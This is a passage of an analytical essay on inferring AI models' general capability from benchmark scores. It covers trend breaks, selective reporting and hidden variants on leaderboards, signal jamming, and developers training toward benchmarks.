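Krakauer describes this as the rise and fall of the general factor. On this account, developers at first all used larger models and more data, so all abilities rose together. They then specialised through reasoning models, tools and training for code.

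The last row can't support that account because it covers only four models. With so few, four unrelated benchmarks would produce a first component explaining a little over 60% of the variance on average, by chance. Even with seven models, the study's shuffled data reached 64% about one time in twenty. The result for the latest period is therefore compatible with no general factor, and also with a strong one that happened to look weak in these four models. Krakauer calls the second dimension "suggestive" and notes that parallel analysis can't be applied to so few models.

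The stronger evidence comes from five benchmarks with seven models in each of the two middle periods. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, and both shares were larger than chance would produce. Krakauer considers the decline real because models released within six months of one another have almost no time trend. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, so shared progress could have raised the correlations more in that period.

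The sample is also too small to establish a decline. If all five benchmarks correlated equally, the shares would imply correlations of 0.90 and 0.71. With seven models per period, the difference between those values is less than one standard error for a single pair of benchmarks. Even a real decline wouldn't have to mean specialisation. The share would fall by the same amount if the later models were closer together in general capability, with about half the earlier standard deviation in *g*.

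The evidence that the factor changed direction is weaker still. When the model DeepSeek V3 entered the five-benchmark analysis, the first component rotated by 6.4 degrees, which Krakauer calls "The Great Rotation". Two components that far apart have a cosine of 0.994, so they would rank models almost identically. Dropping DeepSeek V3 from the full sample rotates the component by 5.6 degrees, so much of the apparent change depends on one model.

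Krakauer also reports hidden trade-offs. After removing the first component, 7 of the 10 correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. An average near that value is almost guaranteed because the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights on the first component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to nearly zero. Five numbers that always add up to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25, whether or not there are trade-offs. The departures from that average are more informative. The remainders for MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.59, and those for GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests two clusters of skills.

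### Predictions for stronger models

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025), a larger study, shows what can happen when analysts apply relationships learned from weaker models to stronger ones. It tested 11 ways of estimating a model's score on a full benchmark from its answers to 50 questions, using 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. Most of the methods learn from older models how answers to the chosen questions relate to the full score.

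In one test, the researchers drew the known models and the new ones at random from the same pool. In the other, the methods learned from the weakest half of the models and then estimated scores for the top 30%. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
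| Principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Item response model | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Prediction corrected by the sampled answers | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression was much better than a plain average for similar models but about three times worse for stronger ones. Even with 200 questions, regression was off by 11.1 points for stronger models, while the plain average's error fell to 2.0.

Some of this error comes from shrinkage, because the regression pulls uncertain predictions toward the scores of the models it learned from, all of which were weaker. The results don't show how much of the error comes from shrinkage and how much from changed relationships between questions. The test was also severe. It skipped the fifth of the models that fell between the two groups, so the jump in capability was larger than for a typical new release. The item response model held up better, perhaps because its S-shaped curve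 extrapolates sensibly.

The last method in the table was the only one that beat the plain average in both tests. It predicts the new model's answers to the questions outside the sample, measures how far the same predictions miss on the 50 sampled questions, and corrects the total by that amount. If the old relationships no longer hold, the correction removes most of the resulting bias. Its advantage for stronger models was modest, about 13% with 50 questions and 2% with 200. An observer of *g* should therefore check old loadings against some complete results from new models before relying on them.

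### What changed in 2024

Capability may have begun to rise faster. Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the index values of record-setting models. The best fit put the break in April 2024, with the later line rising 1.95 times as fast as the earlier one. But when they ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method detected every one, only about 40% of its detections would be correct.

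Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a more careful test, fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted the following months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. On three of four measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics questions), two separate lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

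Using data to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates progress at 14 index points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. The two trend lines are almost 5 points apart in September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

The same data give some reason to doubt that reasoning models account for the whole break. GPT-4 had an index of 126.2 in March 2023, and the record had risen only to 126.5 by February 2024. A year later, GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model, reached 137.6. Non-reasoning models improved by 11 points in that year, nearly as fast as the later trend. This fits a break in April 2024 better than one in September. However, the early values are imprecise. GPT-4's interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and its June 2023 version has an index of 121.9. If GPT-4's original value is too high, progress before 2024 was faster than it looks, and the acceleration was smaller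 than it looks.

**A change in the benchmark mix** could also alter the index's slope. New benchmarks replace old ones as models reach the ceiling, and the index relies on the same kind of curve fitting them all. If the newer benchmarks happen to suit reasoning models, capability will seem to speed up when those benchmarks enter the index. The mathematics index also accelerated. It reduces this problem by staying within one subject and analysing individual questions, but its questions still came from several tests of different ages.

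**A change in what developers optimise** is harder to rule out. Epoch AI points out that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. This suits them to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily miss a change in trend.

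In factor terms, a group factor for easily checked work may have accelerated while *g* did not. Suppose 70% of the weight in an index is on such benchmarks. If *g* continued to rise by 6 points a year and skill at checkable work rose by a further 11.4, the index would rise by

6 + 0.7 × 11.4 = 14 points a year

The remaining 30% of benchmarks would still be rising at 6. The evidence for faster progress in mathematics and programming is good, because several measures agree and the curves predicted later data. The evidence is much weaker for general capability, and better evidence would have to come from long-running tests of work that is hard to check automatically.

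### Keeping the scale fixed

An analyst can model each loading, like capability itself, as changing slowly over time. But then a 10-point rise in the average score could mean that *g* rose by 10 with a loading of 1, or by 5 with a loading of 2. If every loading is free to change, the analyst can't use the scores to tell faster progress from more sensitive benchmarks. The analyst therefore has to hold some loadings fixed in the model, and needs a reason to believe that those loadings stayed constant in reality.

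Repeated anchor tests can help compare models released at different times. The evaluator keeps a set of questions unchanged and gives it to every new model under the same conditions. Old models are equally useful because a stored model doesn't change. If its average score on the anchor questions moves by more than chance, the test set-up must have changed. Running old models on new benchmarks also allows direct comparison with new models. These checks work only while developers keep old models available, and the anchor questions must be hard enough that new models don't reach the maximum score.

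A break test is most convincing when the analyst names the date in advance. Searching for the date with the largest change will often turn up a break even in steady data, so the test needs a higher threshold for significance. Overlapping data can also produce false breaks. Krakauer recalculated the first component's share as each model joined the sample, tested for a break by shuffling the order of those shares, and found a significant one in early 2024 (*p* = 0.004). But successive shares were similar because they had all but one model in common, and shuffling removes that similarity. The *p*-value is therefore probably too small, and Krakauer warns that the test does not distinguish a trend from a structural change.

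Comparing models within one release window avoids most of these difficulties, since the benchmarks and training methods have had little time to change. At 14 index points a year, the trend alone produces a standard deviation of about 2 points among models released evenly over six months, and about 4 points over a year. Among close rivals, this spread could easily exceed the real differences, so the window should be short or the analysis should include a drift term. But short windows contain few models. If two benchmarks have a true correlation of 0.25, an estimate from eight models is typically off by about 0.35. Estimating *β* reliably for current models therefore requires testing many models at about the same time on the same benchmarks, including both ordinary models and record holders.

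## When developers choose which scores to publish

Averaging several benchmarks works because their unique parts tend to cancel, but only if nobody looks at the results before deciding which ones to include. Under selective reporting, a developer chooses which results to publish based on how they came out. The published scores then have mostly positive unique parts, and averaging them doesn't remove the excess.

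### The best four of twelve

Suppose a developer tests its model on 12 benchmarks like the one in the running case and publishes the four highest scores. All 12 scores contain the same *g*, so the four published scores are the ones with the largest unique parts.

Statisticians call the *k*th largest of *n* random draws an order statistic. For draws from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, its expected value is

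*n*! / ((*k* − 1)! (*n* − *k*)!) × ∫ *z* *φ*(*z*) (1 − Φ(*z*))^(*k* − 1) Φ(*z*)^(*n* − *k*) d*z*

Here *φ*(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at *z* and Φ(*z*) is the fraction of the area under the curve to the left of *z*. The integral weights each value of *z* by the chance that one draw lands there, *k* − 1 draws land above it and the rest land below. The factor in front counts the ways to choose which draw lands at *z*, which land above it and which land below.

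The four largest of 12 draws have expected values of 1.63, 1.12, 0.79 and 0.54, which average 1.02. The unique part of a score has a standard deviation of √75, or 8.66 points, so selection raises the published average by 1.02 × 8.66 = 8.8 points.

An observer who takes the four scores at face value uses the ordinary weight for four benchmarks, 0.57, and so overestimates *g* by 0.57 × 8.8 = 5.0 points, or one standard deviation. An average model would seem more capable than 84% of its contemporaries. Over all models, the typical error is 5.8 points, compared with 5.0 from ignoring the scores and assuming that every model is average.

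Publishing more scores makes the problem worse if the developer still picks the best third. If the developer publishes the best 40 of 120, the published average is about 9.4 points too high. The ordinary weight rises to 0.93, because 40 unselected scores would be very informative, so the overestimate grows to almost 9 points.

About 7.5 of the original 8.8 points come from task-specific skill and only 1.3 from measurement error. Rerunning the four published benchmarks would therefore produce nearly the same high scores.

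If every developer published its best four of 12 scores, the published scores on each benchmark would average 58.8, and comparisons between developers would still be fair. But a developer that published all 12 would look 8.8 points worse than equally capable rivals, so each developer has a reason to publish only its best scores if the others do.

### Correcting for a known rule

An observer who knows the rule can subtract the expected excess before shrinking:

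estimated *g* = 0.71 × (published average − 50 − 8.8)

The weight is higher than 0.57 because the average of the best four scores has less unique variance (about 10.4 squared points) than the average of four arbitrary scores (18.75). The best four also provide information about the other eight, which must all be lower. After the correction, the typical error is 2.7 points, compared with 3.3 for four benchmarks picked at random.

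Suppose the developer's new model, which scored 70 on the coding benchmark, also has published scores of 66, 63 and 61. The average is 65. The ordinary formula gives an estimated *g* of 8.6 points above average, and the corrected one gives 4.4. If the observer doesn't know how many benchmarks the developer ran, the same four scores support very different estimates:

| Benchmarks run | Expected rise in the average of the best four | Estimated *g* for a published average of 65 |
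|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 8.6 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| 20 | 11.5 | 2.6 |

A narrow spread among the published scores is slight evidence that the developer chose the best ones. The unique parts of four arbitrary scores have a standard deviation of 8.7 points, compared with only about 4.8 for the best four of 12. Scores as close together as 70, 66, 63 and 61 are therefore a little suspicious, though four numbers are too few to measure spread well.

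### Private variants in Chatbot Arena

Developers also choose among versions of a model. If a company has five equally good candidates and publishes only the highest score, measurement error alone raises that score by an average of 3.9 points in the running case.

The best-known evidence of this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a site that compares models by users' votes. It converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two models' ratings determines how often one is expected to beat the other. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes.

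In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. They found that some companies tested many private variants and published a rating only for the one they released. For January to March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, all tested in the month before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate vision leaderboard. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

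They also entered two identical copies of one model there. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Then they entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which had looked like good candidates for release. These received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the 17-point gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't refute the argument, because a developer that can publish the better of two noisy ratings benefits from the noise.

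The two sides disagree most about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues' simulation doesn't settle it, since they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage of their paper and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. LMArena objected that the simulation drew ratings from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. In LMArena's own simulation, the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gained about 11 points, and the gain faded as new votes came in.

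Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so with 1,000 votes the estimated gain would be about 19 points. That would give a model only about 53% of votes against an otherwise equal model, but it could move the model several places on a crowded leaderboard.

Variants may get different ratings by luck or because some are better. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note defending the Arena, argues that only luck is a problem, since benchmarks are partly meant to help developers find their best model.

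This is a good defence if the aim is to learn which model voters prefer, but it is weaker for estimating *g*, because a variant can please voters more without being more capable in general. The software developer Simon Willison notes that answers tend to do better on the site if they have bulleted lists or are a particular length.

In the running case, suppose 27 variants have the same *g*, but their task-specific skill on one benchmark varies with a variance of 16 squared points, and measurement error adds another 11. The best score will average 10.4 points above the variants' mean, with 6.2 points coming from skill and 4.2 from measurement error. Fresh tests of the best-scoring variant would, on average, remove the 4.2 points due to error but not the 6.2 due to skill.

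LMArena has since adopted a policy, dated September 2025, under which any developer may test several variants before release and withdraw them. If a model was tested anonymously before its release, the site marks its rating as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes. The new votes should remove most of the luck from the rating. The policy doesn't require anyone to publish the ratings of rejected variants or say how many there were.

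### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many hidden variants a developer could have tried before a model's published lead over a given rival would no longer be statistically significant.

Picking the best of several variants inflates the reported score less when the variants are similar. Versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, so a lucky set of questions raises all their scores together. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the expected gain from picking the best is √(1 − *ρ*) times what it would be with independent errors. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

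The correlation is hard to estimate even when researchers have all the variants. In one family of models, Yang and Chen measured a correlation of 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 for the average of the GSM8K and MMLU scores. The average weighted the two benchmarks equally, although GSM8K had 1,319 questions and MMLU had 14,042. GSM8K therefore produced 91% of the sampling variance, and the variants agreed less on its questions. When the researchers resampled MMLU's subjects instead of its individual questions, the correlation for the average rose to 0.92.

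They applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was not significant even assuming no hidden variants. Of the three significant leads, the third-ranked model's would no longer be significant if its developer had tried three or more variants. Ordinary sampling error already makes most small leads unreliable, so hidden variants are a secondary problem for them.

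The method tests for a real lead on the benchmark, but such a lead could still come from task-specific skill. It doesn't cover developers that use the results of one variant to design the next. Xu and colleagues' correction for the winner's luck assumes a fixed set of models, so it doesn't address hidden variants.

### Choosing the settings and the date

A developer that publishes a score on a standard benchmark can still choose how to run the test. Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives an example from OpenAI's 2024 announcement of GPT-4o. The announcement reported an MMLU score of 88.7% for GPT-4o, using a prompt that asked it to reason step by step. The rival models' scores came from tests without that prompt, and GPT-4o scored 87.2% under those conditions. OpenAI disclosed its own method in a caption, but readers could easily miss that the rival models were tested differently.

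The effect can be much larger. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, from two different testing programs. Readers usually can't check for such differences. According to Evaluation Cards' *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, 78% of the results in its collection leave out at least one detail of the test set-up, most often the maximum output length.

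Independent analysts can unintentionally introduce a similar bias. Epoch AI's capabilities index uses each model's best score across settings such as reasoning effort and the company hosting the model, which favours lucky runs. In the running example, the best score is on average 3.9 points too high with five equally good settings and 1.9 points too high with two. The bias would cancel if every model had the same number of settings. But a model with five gains about 2 points over a model with two, which equals 0.4 index points on a steep benchmark like ARC-AGI and 1 point on a shallow one like WeirdML.

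If one setting is clearly the best, developers usually publish its score, and the bias is small. But the best setting may differ between benchmarks, so the index can reflect a combination of scores that no user could get from a single setting.

Developers also decide when to stop testing and release. Suppose a company repeatedly tests a model whose true level on a benchmark is 68, and announces it as soon as a score exceeds a rival's 70. Each test has a 27% chance of beating 70, so the company needs about four tests on average. The announced score averages 72, four points above the true level. Someone tracking capability over time would see a jump at each release, partly because the developer waited for a high score before announcing the model.

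Singh and colleagues point to rapid changes of leader in Chatbot Arena. A Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, a ChatGPT model on 20 November and another Gemini model the next day. They argue that one company is unlikely to top the list twice in a week unless it is testing several variants at once.

The date of a rival's score matters as well. When Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4's original results from March 2023. Chan found that the newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. He considered Anthropic's choice reasonable because OpenAI had published the older figures, but many readers thought the comparison was with the current model.

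### When silence is bad news

If developers publish good scores and withhold bad ones, a missing score is evidence of a bad one. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out how strong that evidence should be. They considered a seller who knows the quality of a product and can either prove it to buyers or say nothing. Proof is free, and the seller can't lie. Buyers know that the seller has the information.

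Suppose scores on a benchmark average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and observers assume that a model with no published score is average. Every developer with a score above 50 then publishes it, so the missing scores average 42. Once observers realise this, developers with scores between 42 and 50 do better to publish too, and the missing scores average 36. The same reasoning applies to scores between 36 and 42, and so on, until only a developer with the worst possible score has nothing to gain by publishing. Observers should therefore assume that a missing score is the worst possible one.

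The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this reasoning fails if observers aren't sure the seller has any information. Some developers publish no score because they never ran the test, and a developer that withholds a poor score can pass for one of them.

Let *p* be the chance that a developer ran the test, and let *t* be the score, in standard deviations from the average, that observers expect when they see no result. Developers publish anything above *t*. The silent group consists of developers that didn't run the test, whose expected score is average, and those that ran it and scored below *t*. The average for the whole group has to equal *t*:

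*t* = −*p* *φ*(*t*) / (1 − *p* + *p* Φ(*t*))

| Chance that the developer ran the test | Expected score if none is published | Share of developers with results that withhold them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.2 | 39% |
| 80% | 43.6 | 26% |
| 95% | 38.4 | 12% |
| 99% | 32.8 | 4% |

One unpublished benchmark score is only weak evidence about *g*. If there is an 80% chance that the developer ran the test, the expected score is 6.4 points below average. Only a quarter of that shortfall reflects shared capability, so the estimate of *g* falls by 1.6 points. The estimate would fall further if the developer left out several benchmarks that rivals routinely report.

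Real announcements usually leave observers in Dye's position. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 developers highlighted in announcing 139 models during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they counted, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. Because developers have so many benchmarks to choose from, outsiders can't tell which ones a developer tried.

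These figures don't prove that developers hid bad results. Baack and colleagues examined announcements, not technical reports, so a score missing from an announcement may appear in the technical report. Developers also build models for different purposes and may not all run the same tests. But a few benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond, were so widely used that it is reasonable to assume a leading developer ran them.

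The same reasoning supports Chan's suspicion that GPT-4o may have done worse than Claude 3 Opus on the benchmarks OpenAI left out of its announcement. The announcement included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3. OpenAI had probably run the other four, since they were well-known tests with recent results from a close rival.

Developers sometimes have innocent reasons for omitting a score. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores for MMLU or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Several leading models already score above 90 on MMLU, so readers would learn little from another such score. The same study warns that developers may also omit a benchmark because of cost or marketing strategy. An observer should therefore consider what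 the model would probably have scored before treating a missing score as a sign of weakness. The missing scores still make these two models harder to compare with the Indian models, whose strongest results are on MMLU and MATH-500.

### Independent tests

Epoch AI accepts that developers may cherry-pick the scores they report, but it also runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards. It says that these sources report results "regardless of outcome", which reduces the effect of cherry-picking.

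The list of benchmarks in Epoch AI's index supports this defence for recent models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 benchmarks itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' scores for the other 14. Most of those 14 are older tests, such as MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. Selective reporting should therefore inflate older models' scores more than recent models' scores, which would make progress look slightly slower than it was.

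Outside leaderboards fully prevent selective reporting only if their operators decide which models to test, because developers who submit their own entries can hold back poor ones. When Epoch AI runs its own tests, it gives priority to leading models from the main laboratories. This also leaves gaps, but they are less harmful because Epoch AI chooses the models before it knows their scores.

Requiring at least four scores per model does not protect against selective publication. The developer that publishes its best four of 12 scores would meet the requirement, and because the index hardly shrinks its estimates, nearly all of the 8.8-point excess would carry over into the index. Adding independent scores on eight other benchmarks would reduce the excess in the average to 2.9 points. If those eight were the ones the developer had omitted, the excess would disappear. An evaluator with a limited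 budget should therefore start with well-known benchmarks that are missing from the developer's announcement.

Epoch AI has also compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for eight models. The differences ranged from −2.7 to +2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. In seven cases the published score came from the developer, and these scores averaged 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a standard error of about 1. The comparison makes large exaggerations on this benchmark unlikely, but it does not rule out an average inflation of 2 or 3 points. It also covers only published scores, so it would not reveal that a developer had reported four results accurately and withheld eight others.

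### Commitments, counts and models of missing scores

A developer could avoid selection by naming its four benchmarks before running any tests. The ordinary weight of 0.57 would then be correct if the developer couldn't predict the results. In practice, it knows where its previous models did well. If its forecasts of the unique parts correlate at 0.5 with the actual values, choosing the most promising four of 12 raises the average by half of 8.8, or 4.4 points. Developers have less room for this kind of selection when an outside body sets the list or when the list stays the same from one release to the next.

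If developers disclosed how many benchmarks they ran, an observer could use the right row of the earlier table. A count of model variants helps less, because 27 near-copies give a developer far less choice than 27 different models. Publishing all the scores is better. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena do this, and that it limit each developer to about three variants in testing at a time. Batzner and colleagues have built a public database that records who ran each test and keeps conflicting results side by side. It makes selection among published results easier to see, but contributors can't add a score that a developer never disclosed.

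**Modelling the missing scores.** Without such disclosures, an analyst can include the gaps in the statistical model. For each value of *g*, the published scores count as usual, and each missing score contributes the probability that it would be missing:

P(missing given *g*) = 1 − *p* + *p* × P(score below the developer's threshold given *g*)

In the best-four case, the analyst knows that the eight missing scores are all below the lowest published one. With published scores of 70, 66, 63 and 61, this calculation gives an estimated *g* of 4.6 points above average, close to the 4.4 from the simpler correction. But the analyst has to assume values for *p* and the threshold, because the published scores fit many combinations of the two.

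Programs that fill in missing scores from published ones usually work as if a score's value had no effect on whether it was published. Their accuracy tests can't reveal this mistake. Zeng and Papailiopoulos, for example, tested their predictions only on published scores that they had hidden. Predictions for scores that developers withheld could be much too high.

An evaluator can check the assumption by running a few of the omitted benchmarks, chosen at random. If the developer published its best four scores of 12, the omitted scores should average about 13 points lower than the published ones. If the developer chose without regard to the results, the expected gap is zero, though chance would typically produce a gap of 6 or 7 points in either direction if the evaluator runs three benchmarks. One check would give only moderate evidence about a single model, but repeating it across a developer's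 releases could show how that developer chooses which scores to publish.

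## When developers train toward the benchmarks

Running the benchmarks that a developer left out can expose selective reporting, but not how the model came to do well on the others. The developer may have prepared it for them. To allow for this, we can add a fourth component to the score:

score = benchmark average + loading × *g* + task-specific component + targeted-training gain + measurement error

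The targeted-training gain is the part of a score that comes from effort aimed at the test, such as training on practice tasks that resemble its questions. Earlier sections included it in task-specific skill. It needs its own term because its size depends on how much attention the score gets.

### Three kinds of gain

In the simplest case, training toward the benchmarks raises every developer's scores by the same known amount, say 6 points. The average of contemporary models then includes the 6 points, so a model's surprise doesn't change and *β* stays at 0.25. The gain matters only in comparisons over time. If last year's models had no such training, observers have to subtract 6 points from this year's apparent progress.

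Suppose instead that the gain varies between developers with a variance of 25, and that a developer's gain on one benchmark doesn't predict its gain on another. The total variance rises from 100 to 125, and *β* falls to 25/125, or 0.20. The new model's 20-point surprise now implies a *g* 4 points above average instead of 5. Averaging across benchmarks still works because the gains partly cancel. A composite of 12 benchmarks has a common share of 25/(25 + 100/12), or 0.75, compared with 0.80 without the gains.

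The third case is much worse. A developer that buys practice tasks for every well-known benchmark raises all its scores together. If this gain again has a variance of 25, it doesn't shrink in the average:

common share = 25 / (25 + 25 + 75/12) = 0.44

| Targeted-training gain | *β* for one benchmark | Common share of 12 benchmarks | Limit with unlimited benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every developer | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1 |
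| Unrelated across benchmarks | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The same on all of a developer's benchmarks | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

An observer could not detect the third case with a factor analysis. The correlation between any two benchmarks rises from 0.25 to 50/125, or 0.40, so the benchmarks appear to measure *g* better than before. An observer who treated the shared variance as *g* would give the composite a weight of 50/56.25, or 0.89. For a model that scored 20 points above average on all 12 benchmarks, the observer would estimate a *g* 17.8 points above average, twice the correct 8.9.

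The gain may also be correlated with *g*. If the correlation is 0.5, perhaps because the strongest developers can afford the most practice data, *β* for one benchmark returns to 0.25. If it is −0.5, perhaps because weaker developers try harder to look good, *β* falls to 0.125. The total variance is then 100, the same as before anyone trained for the test, so the change could not be detected from the spread of scores.

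### Holmström's signal jamming

Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, analysed a manager whose ability nobody knows. Employers judge ability from results, which also depend on effort and luck, so the manager works harder to look more able. But employers expect this extra effort and subtract its effect, so on average they judge ability correctly.

However, a manager who stopped making this effort would look less able, because employers subtract the effort they expect whether or not the manager makes it. Economists call this signal jamming, a term which appears in the title of a 1986 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole. In *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, Heinsalu (2018) fixed some mathematical errors in Holmström's paper and found that the results remain qualitatively the same.

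The same reasoning applies to benchmarks. Suppose a developer values each point of estimated *g* at 1, and raising a score by *t* points costs *t*²/40. If observers give the score a weight of 0.25, the extra points are worth 0.25*t*. The developer does best at *t* = 5, where the cost of one more point equals its value. All developers in the same position train for 5 points, observers subtract 5, and no developer's estimated *g* rises. A developer that skipped this training would save 0.625 but score 5 points lower, which would reduce its estimated *g* by 1.25.

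In Holmström's model, this incentive fades for a manager whose ability is fixed, because each new result changes employers' opinion less than the last. The incentive persists if the manager's ability keeps changing. AI developers are in a similar situation to this second manager, since each release is a new model and observers give its scores substantial weight.

*Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English language models, includes a similar game about contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or close copies in the training data. Each developer's benefit depends on how far its contamination exceeds the average, but contamination also has downsides and a risk of detection. Depending on how large the downsides are, either no developer contaminates or all of them settle at the same positive level, where they bear the downsides without gaining an advantage.

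### Manipulable signals

Holmström's observers can subtract the effort because they know how much to expect, but they can't do this if developers differ in ways that outsiders don't see. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) give each person two hidden traits, a natural action and a gaming ability. The natural action is what the person would do if nobody were judging, and gaming ability determines how easily the person can improve on it. As the stakes rise, the observed action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

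They also found that showing the action to additional observers can leave the existing observers worse informed. If only researchers read a benchmark, developers have little reason to train for it. Once customers and investors read it too, researchers may learn less from the same scores.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, ask what weight an observer should put on such a signal. In their model,

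observed score = natural score + *m* × weight × gaming ability

where *m* measures how easy the score is to manipulate. The manipulation grows with the weight, because a higher score is worth more when observers rely on it more.

A naive observer estimates the weight from scores that developers produced before anyone used them to judge capability. The estimate is correct for those scores, but once the observer starts using it, developers respond and the relationship it was based on no longer holds. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control.

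In the running case, a developer with average gaming ability has the same cost of raising a score as in the last example, but gaming ability now varies, so the gain has a variance of 25 when the weight is 0.25. The observer re-estimates the weight from the new scores and gets 0.20. Developers then train less because a higher score benefits them less, the variance of the gain falls to 16, and the next estimate is 0.22. The estimates settle at 0.21, the weight that is correct for the scores developers produce in response to it.

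Frankel and Kartik's main result is that an observer who can commit to a weight in advance should choose one below this settling point. At the settling point, the weight already makes the best use of the scores, so reducing it slightly does almost no harm. The reduction also discourages some manipulation, which makes every score more informative. Lowering the weight therefore helps at first, but past some point further reductions do more harm than good.

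| Weight | One benchmark | Typical error (points) | Composite of 12, shared gain | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scores before the training | 0.25 | 4.5 | 0.80 | 4.6 |
| After repeated re-estimation | 0.21 | 4.4 | 0.57 | 3.3 |
| Best weight to commit to | 0.19 | 4.4 | 0.50 | 3.2 |

The composite column assumes that the shared gain has a variance of 25 when observers use the old weight of 0.80. For one benchmark, the choice of weight hardly matters, because most of the uncertainty comes from ordinary task-specific skill. For the composite, keeping the old weight doubles the typical error, which was 2.2 points before developers trained for the tests. Most of the improvement comes from re-estimating the weight, and committing to a lower weight adds little.

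Commitment helps more when manipulation is the main problem. In Frankel and Kartik's own example, manipulation is the only source of error. The naive weight is 1, the settling point is 0.68, and the best commitment is 0.59. Committing to 0.59 reduces the average squared error by about 9% from its level at the settling point.

That commitment is hard to keep. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, the data they produce would justify 0.74, so the observer is always tempted to raise the weight. The commitment also requires influence over developers. A small investor who discounts benchmark scores doesn't change how developers train and only makes worse estimates. The publisher of a widely read index might be able to change developers' behaviour by giving less weight to the benchmarks that are easiest to train for.

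*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a 2026 survey, covers the same problem in machine learning, where a prediction is called "performative" if it changes the data it is meant to predict. Even a carefully estimated weight may not stay correct. Epoch AI acknowledges that its capabilities index may overestimate some models because developers can optimise for certain benchmarks.

Frankel and Kartik assume that the observer cares only about the natural score. They note that a college might also value an applicant's ability to study for a test, since it could help in later courses, and that giving this ability enough weight can reverse their conclusion. Some of the preparation AI models receive for benchmarks is also useful in itself.

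### Memorised answers, practised formats and narrow skill

A model's benchmark score can rise because the questions leaked into its training data, because it practised the test's format, or because it learned to do the kind of work the test samples. Memorising an answer doesn't help with any other question. Practice on the format helps with new questions in the same style, but not when the same task comes in another form. Training in the work itself can produce a real skill that users value, even if it does little for unrelated tasks.

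Only some training toward benchmarks is illegitimate. A developer that deliberately trains on the test questions and presents the score as evidence of ability is misleading its readers. Test questions can also leak into training data by accident, because training data and many benchmarks both come from the web. Training a model to write better code is ordinary product development, and it becomes a problem for observers only if they read the higher coding score as a rise in general capability.

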